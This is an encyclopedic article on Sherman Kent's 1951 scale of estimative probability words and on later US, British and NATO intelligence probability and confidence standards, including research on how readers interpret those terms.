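# Sherman Kent's Scale of Estimative Probability and Its Legacy in Intelligence Standards and Research

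## Kent's table of odds and its first uses, 1951 to the 1990s

Estimative probability is an intelligence analyst's judgment of how likely a statement is to be true or an event is to happen. Analysts mostly express these judgments in words ("probable", "unlikely", "almost certain"), and two readers can take the same word to mean quite different chances. In the early 1950s Sherman Kent, a historian at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), drew up a table that matched five such phrases to percentages. His colleagues never made it a rule, but American and British intelligence agencies now use similar official lists.

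Kent (1903–1986) taught European history at Yale until the Second World War, when he joined the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency. Davis (2002) writes in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* that if the profession has a founder, it is Kent. He returned to government in November 1950 as deputy head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates. The agency's new director, General Walter Bedell Smith, was setting up the office because the CIA had given no warning of North Korea's invasion of the South that June. Kent ran it from 1952 until he retired at the end of 1967.

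The office produced National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the US intelligence agencies' joint formal assessments for senior policymakers. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* ranks them as the agencies' most authoritative analysis. They were exhausting to write because many people had to agree on the wording. Kent describes the process in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a posthumous collection of his papers. The staff wrote a draft, which was then argued over by a Board of National Estimates whose early members included professors, a general, an admiral and a Boston lawyer. Representatives of the State Department and the armed services then went through the text paragraph by paragraph, and finally the agency chiefs met to approve it or to put a dissent in a footnote.

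Kent thought in odds. Odds of *a* to *b* in favor of an event equal a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so 3 to 1 in favor is 75% and 3 to 1 against is 25%. When the two numbers add up to 100, as in 65 to 35, the number in favor is the percentage.

### "A serious possibility"

Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow in 1948, and by early 1951 its Soviet-aligned neighbors were building up their armies. NIE 29-51, issued on 20 March 1951, assessed the chance of an invasion that year. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from the same spring, quotes the key judgment in full. The estimators could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but given the military and propaganda preparations, they believed that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

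One draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* said that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked", while a revision that the Board had agreed on called the possibility serious. The second wording sounds stronger, but a reader can't tell by how much.

A few days after the Estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the authors had meant. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he then asked the Board members and found that each had had different odds in mind. The lowest was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. He and Max Foster, the Boston lawyer, found this worse than the State Department's misreading. The Board members had spent weeks on the text and agreed on its wording without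 agreeing on how likely an attack was, and they might have made the same mistake in the 28 Estimates before it.

This account rests on Kent's memory thirteen years later, and the members named their odds only after he asked, so some may have made up a number on the spot. But a spread of sixty percentage points is hard to explain by faulty recall or improvisation. The agencies did not change their drafting immediately. On 4 May 1951 they issued a follow-up, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), in which they listed new signs of preparation and said these gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. They repeated "serious possibility" and gave no odds, although Kent, if his dating is right, had known about the problem with the phrase for weeks.

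No invasion came, but that does not show which Board member had judged best, because an event with odds of 65 to 35 in its favor still fails to happen about one time in three.

### Five phrases and a rule about "possible"

Kent and Foster started with "possible," the word that had caused the trouble. Kent reasoned that it covers everything between certainty and impossibility, including a win for a racehorse with three legs. Analysts often have enough evidence to quote odds, and then they should choose a word that conveys them. Kent kept "possible" for matters that were too important to leave out but lacked the evidence for odds. He hoped that the word alone would prompt policymakers to make contingency plans while making clear that the estimators could go no further. His "first cardinal rule" was that nobody may modify "possible," because adding "serious," "distinct" or "remote" implies odds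 that the writer has just said he cannot give.

By convention, estimators could not write that something was impossible to estimate. Kent complained that customers who got that answer asked what the estimators were paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less.

Kent saw part of the rule's weakness. In ordinary speech "possible" also means "not very likely", below 40, 30 or 20%, and a reader who meets too many trivial possibilities stops noticing the important ones. According to Davis, Kent also regarded "may" and "could" as close to meaningless, because they cover everything above 0 and below 100%. Yet both verbs are on Kent's list of accepted synonyms for "possible". The two positions are compatible only if writers use "possible" rarely, and only after honestly trying and failing to find odds.

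Kent and Foster wanted a chart for everything else. They first listed eleven words or phrases that they thought expressed eleven degrees of likelihood, then attached odds to each. This failed because intelligence evidence was too poor to support such fine distinctions, and even when an analyst could reach an exact figure, no word would convey it exactly to the reader. So they started again from the numbers, with five grades. The ranges and odds in the right-hand columns below are calculated from Kent's figures.

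| Phrase | Kent's figure | Range | Approximate odds at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | | |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% | 13 to 1 in favor |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% | 3 to 1 in favor |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% | even |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% | 7 to 3 against |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% | 13 to 1 against |
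| Impossibility | 0% | | |

Kent labeled the whole band between the two extremes "the general area of possibility".

The ranges do not quite cover that band. They omit 60 to 63%, though the word "about" perhaps covers so small a gap. The gap between 12 and 20% is harder to excuse, because it leaves the table with no phrase for a probability such as the chance of rolling a six with one die, about 17%.

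The table is also lopsided. "Probable" sits at 75%, so "probably not" should sit at 25%, but Kent put it at 30%. As a result, whether a judgment fits the table can depend on how it is worded. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 15%. Under the table, the analyst can't write "They will probably not attack," because that phrase needs a chance of at least 20%, but can write "They will probably hold back," because the 85% chance of holding back falls within the range for "probable."

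Kent's own instructions to readers do not match the table exactly. He said that estimators who write "unlikely" mean odds of about three to one against, or 25%, but the table treats "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which it puts at 30%. He also said that if they wrote that Fidel Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they would mean a chance of "five percent or less", whereas the table allows up to 12%. Kent called the categories rough, and these discrepancies are much smaller than the disagreement over Yugoslavia. He worried more about a problem he raised in a footnote. A 30% chance of something dangerous is serious, but an estimator who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound far more dismissive than he intends, and Kent's only remedy was to use more words.

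### Poets and mathematicians

Some colleagues liked the chart and pasted it on their office walls. A few wanted it inside the back cover of every Estimate. Others laughed at it or never bothered to find out what it was. Kent called the opponents who had thought about it "poets", meant as a mild insult, and called his own side "mathematicians". One of his chief deputies, R. Jack Smith, complained that all the 2-to-1 chances and 50-50 odds in recent papers were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". According to Davis, Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet, with an expletive before "poet".

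The poets objected that artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". They also wanted to keep phrases like "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where a writer has a hunch but could never defend "probably". Kent answered that such phrases do suggest odds, but without making the writer take responsibility for them. He had more trouble answering their point that there are as many poets among the readers as among the writers. A table can bind the people who draft an Estimate, but a policymaker who has never seen it, or has forgotten it, will go on reading "probable" as he always has, so the careful writer may do no better than the vague one. Kent admitted that this was true and said he deplored it.

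The best argument on the mathematicians' side is that a fixed vocabulary would have helped the Board itself, even if every policymaker in Washington ignored the definitions. The Board members who wrote "serious possibility" had misunderstood one another, and it would at least have made them argue about whether the chance was nearer 20% or 80% before they signed. Kent also suspected that people liked the vaguer phrases because nobody could hold them to what they had written.

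Kent's office met the same difficulty when it reread its own Estimates. In 1955 the agency chiefs told it to check old Estimates against events, and the staff spent almost three years trying to do so with more than a hundred of them. They had some success with growth rates and the dates on which new weapons came into service. For less tangible matters, Kent wrote, they found it hard "to give a crisp meaning to what we had written", and often they did not know what had really happened either. A table of odds could have fixed only the first of these problems. Everyone was relieved when the exercise petered out.

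The people who favored fixed terms also disagreed about which ones to use, and Kent wrote, "We are in disarray." Military attachés graded the content of their reports from 1 to 6, with "possibly true" as grade 3, but Kent thought the word "possibly" did not belong in the middle of the scale. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what he called "probable", and "probable" for roughly what he called "almost certain".

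Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary fairly early, and opposition from the "poets" was only part of the reason. Foster, his one solid ally, soon left. Using only five phrases would have made the prose unbearable, so writers needed synonyms, and the list kept growing. "We believe" joined the "probable" group, apparently through General Smith himself. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which no writer intends. Kent would have ruled that only "likely" counts, but he lacked the authority, and nobody was going to tell the director of the CIA that a revision he had scribbled on yellow paper at the final meeting was not permitted.

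So Kent resorted to nagging his colleagues one at a time, which he called guerrilla warfare. He set the scheme out systematically only in 1964, after David Wark, who was surveying how intelligence professionals understood such words, asked for his advice. Looking back in the 1970s, Kent thought that there were still no ironclad rules but that "convention had taken root". But the CIA, in a headnote to an online copy of Kent's essay, judged that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail". Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited the 1994 collection, called the vocabulary "charmingly useless".

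### The Defense Intelligence Agency tries percentages

The military adopted the table more readily than the CIA did. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham had worked under Kent at the Office of National Estimates and later ran estimates at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) before becoming its director. Kent noted with some satisfaction that, under Graham, DIA printed the table on the inside cover of its estimates and used the vocabulary rigorously in the text.

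DIA then went further and tried numerical probabilities. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reconstructs the episode from declassified memos and interviews. Much of the pressure came from Pentagon readers, above all Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who was tired of phrases such as "it is believed". Inside the agency, Graham and his colleague General Samuel Wilson felt that if weather forecasters could give percentages, so could intelligence analysts.

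The trial began in January 1976. In selected short notices and appraisals, and in some longer estimates, analysts added a percentage for the chance that a judgment was valid and a letter (A, B or C) for high, medium or low confidence in the source material. This was an early attempt to separate likelihood from what is now called analytic confidence, a rating of how sound a judgment's basis is. A reader could see, for example, that a 90% chance rested on a weak source.

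At the end, DIA surveyed 750 readers of the notices, and 128 replied. A majority favored the percentages, and many of them felt more confidence in DIA's judgments as a result. Respondents had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and started putting percentages on all major judgments in its notices.

This is thin evidence. Only 17% of the readers answered, and those who cared about the experiment were presumably more likely to do so. DIA asked them whether the numbers were useful, not whether they understood the judgments better or whether the judgments were good. In April 1977, by contrast, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reported on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, who seemed content with "probably" and "likely" even though they knew that the words meant different things to different people. None of them cited the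 numerical experiments as an example to follow.

DIA kept using the percentages at least until August 1977, and Marchio thinks it probably continued for about two more years. He found no document that explains why the agency stopped. His most plausible explanation is that the people who wanted the percentages left. Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson, who had become DIA's director, retired that August. Wilson's successor, General Eugene Tighe, had doubted from the start that it "could be done or would be useful". Donald Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices, also told Marchio that some colleagues had too little training and that nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments came true. Without such a record, an analyst cannot know whether the events he rates at 70% happen seven times in ten. Others feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was, and researchers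 have since tested that objection in experiments.

There was even less support at the CIA. One analyst there took a course in statistics for intelligence work, but his office did not support using any of it on political questions. Kent's old office had closed in 1973, and the National Intelligence Council (NIC) eventually took over its role of producing the Estimates. *Yugoslavia After Tito*, an Estimate from 1973, opened with the judgment that "the odds favor" the survival of the federation, but did not give a figure for those odds.

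In December 1982 one of the NIC's senior officers sent its chairman a copy of Kent's essay. He wrote in his covering note that the charts had for a time been general guidance for people drafting and negotiating Estimates. This partly supports Kent's claim about convention. But the officer had the impression that the poets had "returned to the ascendancy" in recent years.

A few Estimates gave figures. Marchio cites one from July 1983 on the Soviet space program, which began with an explanation of its five-step scale, from "very low" (under 10%) to "very high" (over 90%). Between 1992 and 1994, at least four more Estimates, including ones on Russia, Croatia and Iraq, gave key judgments as percentages or "bettor's odds". Most others from those years used only words, and the agencies still had no common definitions for those words.

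## Official probability scales in the United States and Britain since 2004

American agencies still had no common definitions in October 2002, when they issued the Estimate that eventually led to the revival of Kent's idea. They judged in it that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded five months later and found no such weapons. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the Estimate's conclusions went beyond the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

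Better vocabulary would not have corrected the mistake, because the agencies believed what they wrote. But they gave readers little help in deciding how much to rely on it. According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024) later released, the agencies attached confidence levels to their judgments without explaining what the levels meant.

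Congress created that office in December 2004 through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which also ordered regular checks on whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". In March 2005 a presidential commission on weapons intelligence complained that analysts had not adequately explained the basis for their most critical judgments. Marchio quotes the commission's call for "routine analytic practices for quantifying uncertainty", but the first result contained no numbers.

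### "What We Mean When We Say"

In 2005 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) began printing a text box in its Estimates to explain its probability terms. The version that Marchio reproduces has a chart with seven steps: remote, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, probably or likely, very likely, and almost certainly. The NIC called the chart a "rough idea" of how the terms relate. It showed that "very likely" is stronger than "likely", but not whether "likely" means 55% or 80%. Even so, ranking the terms would have made Kent's colleagues decide whether "serious possibility" meant more or less than an even chance.

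The National Intelligence Council (NIC) reserved "might" for cases in which analysts could not assess the likelihood, usually because information was missing or fragmentary. Kent had wanted to use "possible" in nearly the same way. The NIC used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" for unlikely or remote events whose consequences would be serious enough to deserve a mention.

The box also defined three confidence levels. High confidence generally meant that a judgment was based on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue made a solid judgment possible. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but lacked the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or too fragmentary, or that the analysts had serious concerns about their sources. The NIC warned that even a high-confidence judgment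 could be wrong. Sources and Methods' *Part 4 -- Page Five In Detail* (2008), a blog post on the most recent published Estimates, found that the wording of the page had improved from one Estimate to the next. The page's first message was still that an Estimate is a probabilistic judgment and not a statement of fact.

The best-known Estimate to carry the box is the November 2007 one on Iran's nuclear program. It opened with the judgment, made "with high confidence", that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. The key judgments caused an uproar when officials published them that December, because they seemed to undercut both the argument for military action and the Bush administration's campaign for sanctions. President Bush called the language "eye-popping", according to CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*.

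That opening sentence has no likelihood term. The NIC defined "high confidence" as a description of the basis for a judgment, so readers had to guess how probable the halt was.

### ICD 203 and its seven bands

In June 2007, the Director of National Intelligence issued the first government-wide rules on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but it did not list probability terms or define the confidence levels.

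ODNI staff tried to fill the first gap almost at once. They took up proposals by Steven Rieber, who had pointed out in a 2006 conference paper that the agencies had never managed to agree on terms. According to Marchio, the staff drafted standards in 2007 and 2008 but never got them approved as policy. The director, James Clapper, did not sign a new ICD 203 with a scale until 2 January 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) has two interchangeable rows of terms, shown here as columns.

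| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of probability terms in one product. Analysts who do must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

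The scale fixes two faults in Kent's table. It has no gaps between 1% and 99%, and its lower half mirrors its upper half, so if an attack has a 15% chance, the attack is "very unlikely" and restraint, at 85%, is "very likely". But adjacent ranges overlap at their edges, so a judgment of exactly 20% fits both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The scale also leaves out one-in-a-thousand dangers, which may matter a great deal if they are nuclear.

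The National Research Council recommended using numbers in 2011, and Marchio reports that in late 2014 ODNI proposed letting analysts choose between a number and an equivalent phrase. The final directive omitted that option. It does not explicitly address percentages used alone, but it states that for expressions of likelihood, a product "must use one of the following sets of terms". Read literally, this excludes "70%" on its own but does not forbid "likely (about 70%)". Even if the percentage ranges printed under the words count as a third set of terms, an analyst could at most write a range such as "55–80%".

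ODNI has since made two technical amendments, neither of which changed the scale. One put its analytic ombuds, who hears complaints about bias and politicization, at the head of a network of such officials across the agencies. The other requires annual training in the standards. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, still includes ICD 203 under a notice that all such policies are "currently under review". The Federation of American Scientists keeps an independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, which showed no version later than January 2015 in its July 2026 copy. The 2015 scale therefore appears to be still in force in December 2026.

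### Britain's yardstick

Britain may have begun developing an official scale before the United States did. Defence Intelligence, the analytic arm of the Ministry of Defence, says in a public explanation (2023) that it developed a common scale in the early 2000s. In July 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that the government's 2002 public dossier had not made the limits of that intelligence clear enough. The government responded by creating a professional head for its analysts, a post now called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). PHIA maintains the updated scale, the Probability Yardstick, for the whole British assessment community.

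The current bands are in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published that March.

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100% |

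The gaps in the yardstick are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give "a false impression of accuracy". The six gaps are each about five points wide, so taken literally they remove 30% of the scale. Presumably an analyst who thinks the chance is 23% is meant to decide whether it is nearer 20% or 25% and pick the term accordingly. The choice is harder for an analyst who thinks the chances are even, because the yardstick has no term for 50%. Of the two nearest terms, "realistic possibility" is below 50% and "likely" is above it.

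"Realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's first rule, that nobody should attach an adjective to "possible", as does "serious possibility", the phrase that prompted his work on the problem in 1951. PHIA has defined its phrase, which the Yugoslavia Estimate never did, but the definition only helps people who know it. The audience now includes the general public, since Defence Intelligence has used the phrase in social media posts about the war in Ukraine. Someone who reads it there could easily take it to cover a 15% chance, or a 70% one.

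PHIA is stricter about "might" than the NIC was. It gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of wording that implies a judgment without making it clear. Its general rules are looser than the American ones, though. In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) asks analysts to use the yardstick but lets them use other probability language if they explain it. It also wants each judgment to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that it can be proved wrong. The timeframe matters as much as the probability word, because a reader learns little from being told an invasion is "likely" if it could come next week or in ten years.

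NATO's own scale has only five steps: highly unlikely (below 10%), unlikely (10–40%), even chance (40–60%), likely (60–90%) and highly likely (above 90%).

### The same probability on four scales

The next table puts five probabilities through each scale.

| Probability | Kent | ICD 203 | PHIA | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Probably not | Unlikely | No term | Unlikely |
| 42% | Chances about even | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Even chance |
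| 50% | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | No term | Even chance |
| 78% | Probable | Likely | No term | Likely |
| 92% | Almost certain | Very likely | No term | Highly likely |

Kent, ODNI and NATO use equivalent terms for probabilities of 22, 50 and 78%, given that Kent accepted "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not". On the British scale, all three figures fall in gaps between terms. A British analyst would have to change an estimate of 22 or 78% by at least two points to reach a range with a term. An estimate of 50% would have to drop only a fraction of a point, but the nearest term upward is five points away.

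The disagreement at 42% is more serious. An American analyst would call the event "unlikely", a NATO analyst would call it an "even chance", and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds like neither. These agencies read one another's work, so a British reader who applies the British scale to "unlikely" in an American report will think it means 25 to 35%, when the American analyst may have meant anything from 20 to 45%.

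The meaning of "likely" also differs between scales at the upper end. NATO analysts can use it for an 88% chance, which is "very likely" on the U.S. scale and "highly likely" on the British one. Each scale is clear enough by itself, but readers have to know which one a report uses.

### Confidence as a second scale

Analytic confidence is meant to convey how good the grounds for a probability are, which the probability itself leaves out. For example, an observer may initially give an even chance of heads to both an ordinary coin and a magician's coin that nobody has examined. Ten heads in a row would hardly change the estimate for the ordinary coin but would greatly change the estimate for the magician's coin, because the observer had weaker grounds for it.

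Kent did not discuss confidence in his 1964 essay, and for decades the agencies used the word loosely. In the 1950s it could refer to the margin of error in a production statistic. In 1984 an interagency weapons committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched likelihood phrases to percentage ranges. After 2007 every agency had to report confidence, and most used the NIC's three levels, but their criteria differed. The National Intelligence University paper found that all of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

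Analysts often state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. In the 2007 Iran Estimate, they had "low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable fissile material. A writer on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) asked how evidence that inspired so little confidence could make anything probable, and suspected that such wording mostly allowed officials to ignore the Estimate.

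The combination is not quite a contradiction, because weak evidence can tip a judgment a little past even, and "probably" means no more than that. Weak evidence usually cannot justify a judgment of 97%. The university paper makes the same distinction with two imaginary countries. An analyst could plausibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade.

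But the second example can be reversed. An analyst who knows next to nothing about Sylvania can still write that it will almost certainly *not* invade tomorrow, because on any given day hardly any country invades another. The confidence rating then depends on whether that general record counts as part of the evidence. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a preprint from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Jackisch (2026) has the analyst start from the base rate (how often such things happen in comparable cases). The confidence rating governs how far a judgment about the particular case may move the final probability away from that rate.

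American officials tried a simpler remedy after senior readers complained that they could not follow the confidence statements. In June 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that defined probability as the likelihood of an event and confidence as the degree of conviction in the judgment, which mainly reflected trust in the sources. NIC products and material for the President's Daily Brief had to put the two in separate statements. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in the 2015 directive, under which analysts must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

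The rule would have required splitting the sentence about fissile material in two, but it would not have changed the Estimate's famous opening, which gave a confidence level without a likelihood.

It did not end the confusion either. The university paper lists revised guidance from the NIC, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy, some of it as recent as December 2018, and describes an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". The paper traces the trouble to the concept of confidence itself, because the things that make an event look likely, such as good sources and sound reasoning, also raise confidence. It offers the agencies four choices: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

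PHIA specifies what a rating depends on in more detail than ODNI does. British analysts also use high, moderate and low, but they reach the rating with an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigor of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. This explanation is probably more useful to a reader than the rating, because "moderate" could mean thin sources or a fast-moving crisis. A policymaker might respond to thin sources by ordering more collection and to a fast-moving crisis by asking for an update in a week.

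### The 2016 election assessment

In 2025 a single confidence level became the subject of a political fight. On 30 December 2016, the agencies had completed a classified assessment of Russian interference in that year's US presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in its judgment that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence".

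The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered in May 2025, describes how the split over confidence levels arose. The first draft had grouped three Russian goals together: undermining faith in American democracy, damaging Hillary Clinton and helping Trump. Everyone at the coordination meeting accepted high confidence for the first two, which had several good sources. The NSA and a few others objected to high confidence for the third, because the sources were few and uncorroborated and another reading was possible. The drafters therefore separated the third goal from the other two.

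The reviewers agreed with the NSA. According to the assessment's own annex, high confidence generally requires good information "from multiple sources", but the authors had emphasized one highly classified CIA report. They had also left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The reviewers did not dispute the quality of the CIA report, and they called the assessment as a whole "defensible".

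The reviewers' case is strong under the annex's definition. Their claim that "moderate" also fitted ICD 203 better is harder to establish, because ICD 203 does not define the levels. Under that directive, confidence may rest on logic and on understanding of the topic as well as on the quantity and quality of sources. Most of the analysts had reasoned that hurting Clinton meant helping Trump in a two-person race, and the reviewers found this "plausible and sensible". The CIA and the FBI would have had a better argument under the NIC's older wording, which allowed high confidence where the nature of the issue made a solid judgment possible.

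In its 2020 report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the Senate Intelligence Committee had examined the same disagreement and found the differing levels "justified and properly represented", since both agency heads said they had reached the wording openly. The committee mostly asked whether the agencies had handled their disagreement fairly, while the CIA reviewers asked which side had been right.

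Ratcliffe presented the review as proof that Obama-era officials had manipulated intelligence. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, replied that the review criticized the process and one confidence level but did not reject the conclusion. DiResta had led one of the teams that analyzed Russian social media data for the Senate committee, so she was defending a finding that her own work supported, but her description of the review is accurate. The agencies had attached no likelihood term to the "aspired" judgment, so readers had only the confidence level, "high" or "moderate". Anyone who took "moderate confidence" to mean "moderately likely" would have thought that the reviewers had lowered the judgment's probability.

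## How readers interpret the official terms

Kent's opponents had warned that readers would not keep to the definitions in a table of terms. Researchers have tested this since the 1960s by asking people to assign numerical probabilities to the terms. Readers agree fairly well on a few common words, and their interpretations come closest to the official meaning when a report prints the percentages beside the word.

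### Early surveys

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964) reports the survey that prompted Kent's essay. The survey covered 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The main questionnaire listed 41 expressions and asked what chance out of 100 each conveyed, in steps of ten. Wark counted a term as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one and fewer than 20% of respondents refused to give a number.

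Sixteen of the 41 terms passed. Almost every analyst put "almost certainly" within ten points of 90%, and 90% of them put "probably" within ten points of 75%, which is Kent's figure. His table matched their usage less closely for low probabilities. They most often put "probably not" and "unlikely" at 20%, while Kent had chosen 30%.

"Serious possibility" failed the test because only about half of the analysts answered within ten points of the most common answer, and most answers fell between 25 and 95. The Board members who had disagreed over Yugoslavia were therefore typical of their profession. "Possibly" and "we believe" also failed.

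Wark's test was lenient, since it counted two analysts as agreeing even if one read "probably" as 65% and the other as 85%. He suspected that many people who disliked putting numbers on words had not returned the form. The policy officers tended to interpret strong terms a little less strongly than the analysts. Their most common figure for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with 90% for the analysts, although the two groups agreed on "unlikely".

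*Handbook for Decisions Analysis* (Barclay et al., 1977) describes a test in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase and gave a percentage for each. The officers largely agreed about "better than even", but their answers for most other phrases varied widely. A group this small can show that experienced readers disagree, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

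Analysts who choose their own words vary even more. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reviews a 2008 experiment by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, in which 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they normally used and then applied them to the chance that a spinner would stop on red. They listed about eight phrases each and 170 different phrases in total. Each analyst had a workable private scale and mostly ranked the phrases consistently, but a fixed list was needed because the scales did not match.

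### A scale built from ordinary usage

The committees that wrote the official scales did not first measure how people used the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to score, from 0 to 100, how well each of eleven probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) could stand in for each of eight phrases. The eleven scores for a phrase form a curve, called a membership function, that is higher where the phrase fits better. The researchers averaged the curves across analysts and set the boundary between neighboring phrases where their curves crossed, so that each phrase covered the probabilities it fitted better than any other phrase did.

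They then tested the new ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, the figure a British analyst thought best for a phrase fell inside the new range 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American ranges and 56% for the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the British analysts were closer to the American scale than to their own country's.

Part of the new scale's advantage comes from how the test worked. The analysts scored only multiples of ten, and the American ranges for "remote" (1–5%) and "almost certainly" (95–99%) do not contain one, so the American scale was almost bound to fail on those two terms. When Ho and colleagues excluded the extreme phrases, the American scale did about as well as the new one.

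Those extreme phrases are also the hardest to define by ordinary usage. The Canadian analysts' best figures averaged 23% for "remote chance" and 84% for "almost certainly". A scale based on those averages would have no words for a 2% or a 98% chance. An agency therefore has to teach readers new meanings for the phrases at the ends of the scale.

Giving readers a table that defines the terms does not work well. Ho and colleagues reanalyzed a survey about the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, which reserves "very likely" for chances above 90%. Members of the public read sentences from a report and could consult the panel's table, but only 27% of British and 25% of Australian best estimates fell within the official ranges. Ranges based on how Americans used the words captured 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the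 Australian ones.

### Printing the range beside the word

Readers' interpretations match the American scale better than the IPCC's, but how the terms are presented matters a great deal. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from real US intelligence reports, such as a judgment that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant.

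The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw only the terms. Another could click a link to the official table, and a third could hover over a term to see its probability range. The last saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, later reanalyzed the same answers with a different measure of agreement. The table gives both sets of results.

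| What readers saw | Overlap with the official range (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap with the official range (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates inside the official range (Wintle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Wintle and colleagues scored each reader by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span the two ranges cover. Mandel and Irwin gave the example of a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75%. The official range is 55–80%, so the overlap is 15 points, the total span is 25, and the score is 60%. Mandel and Irwin objected that this reader has understood the term perfectly well and loses marks for being more precise than the scale. They instead divided the overlap by the width of the reader's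 own range, which gives 15/15, or 100%.

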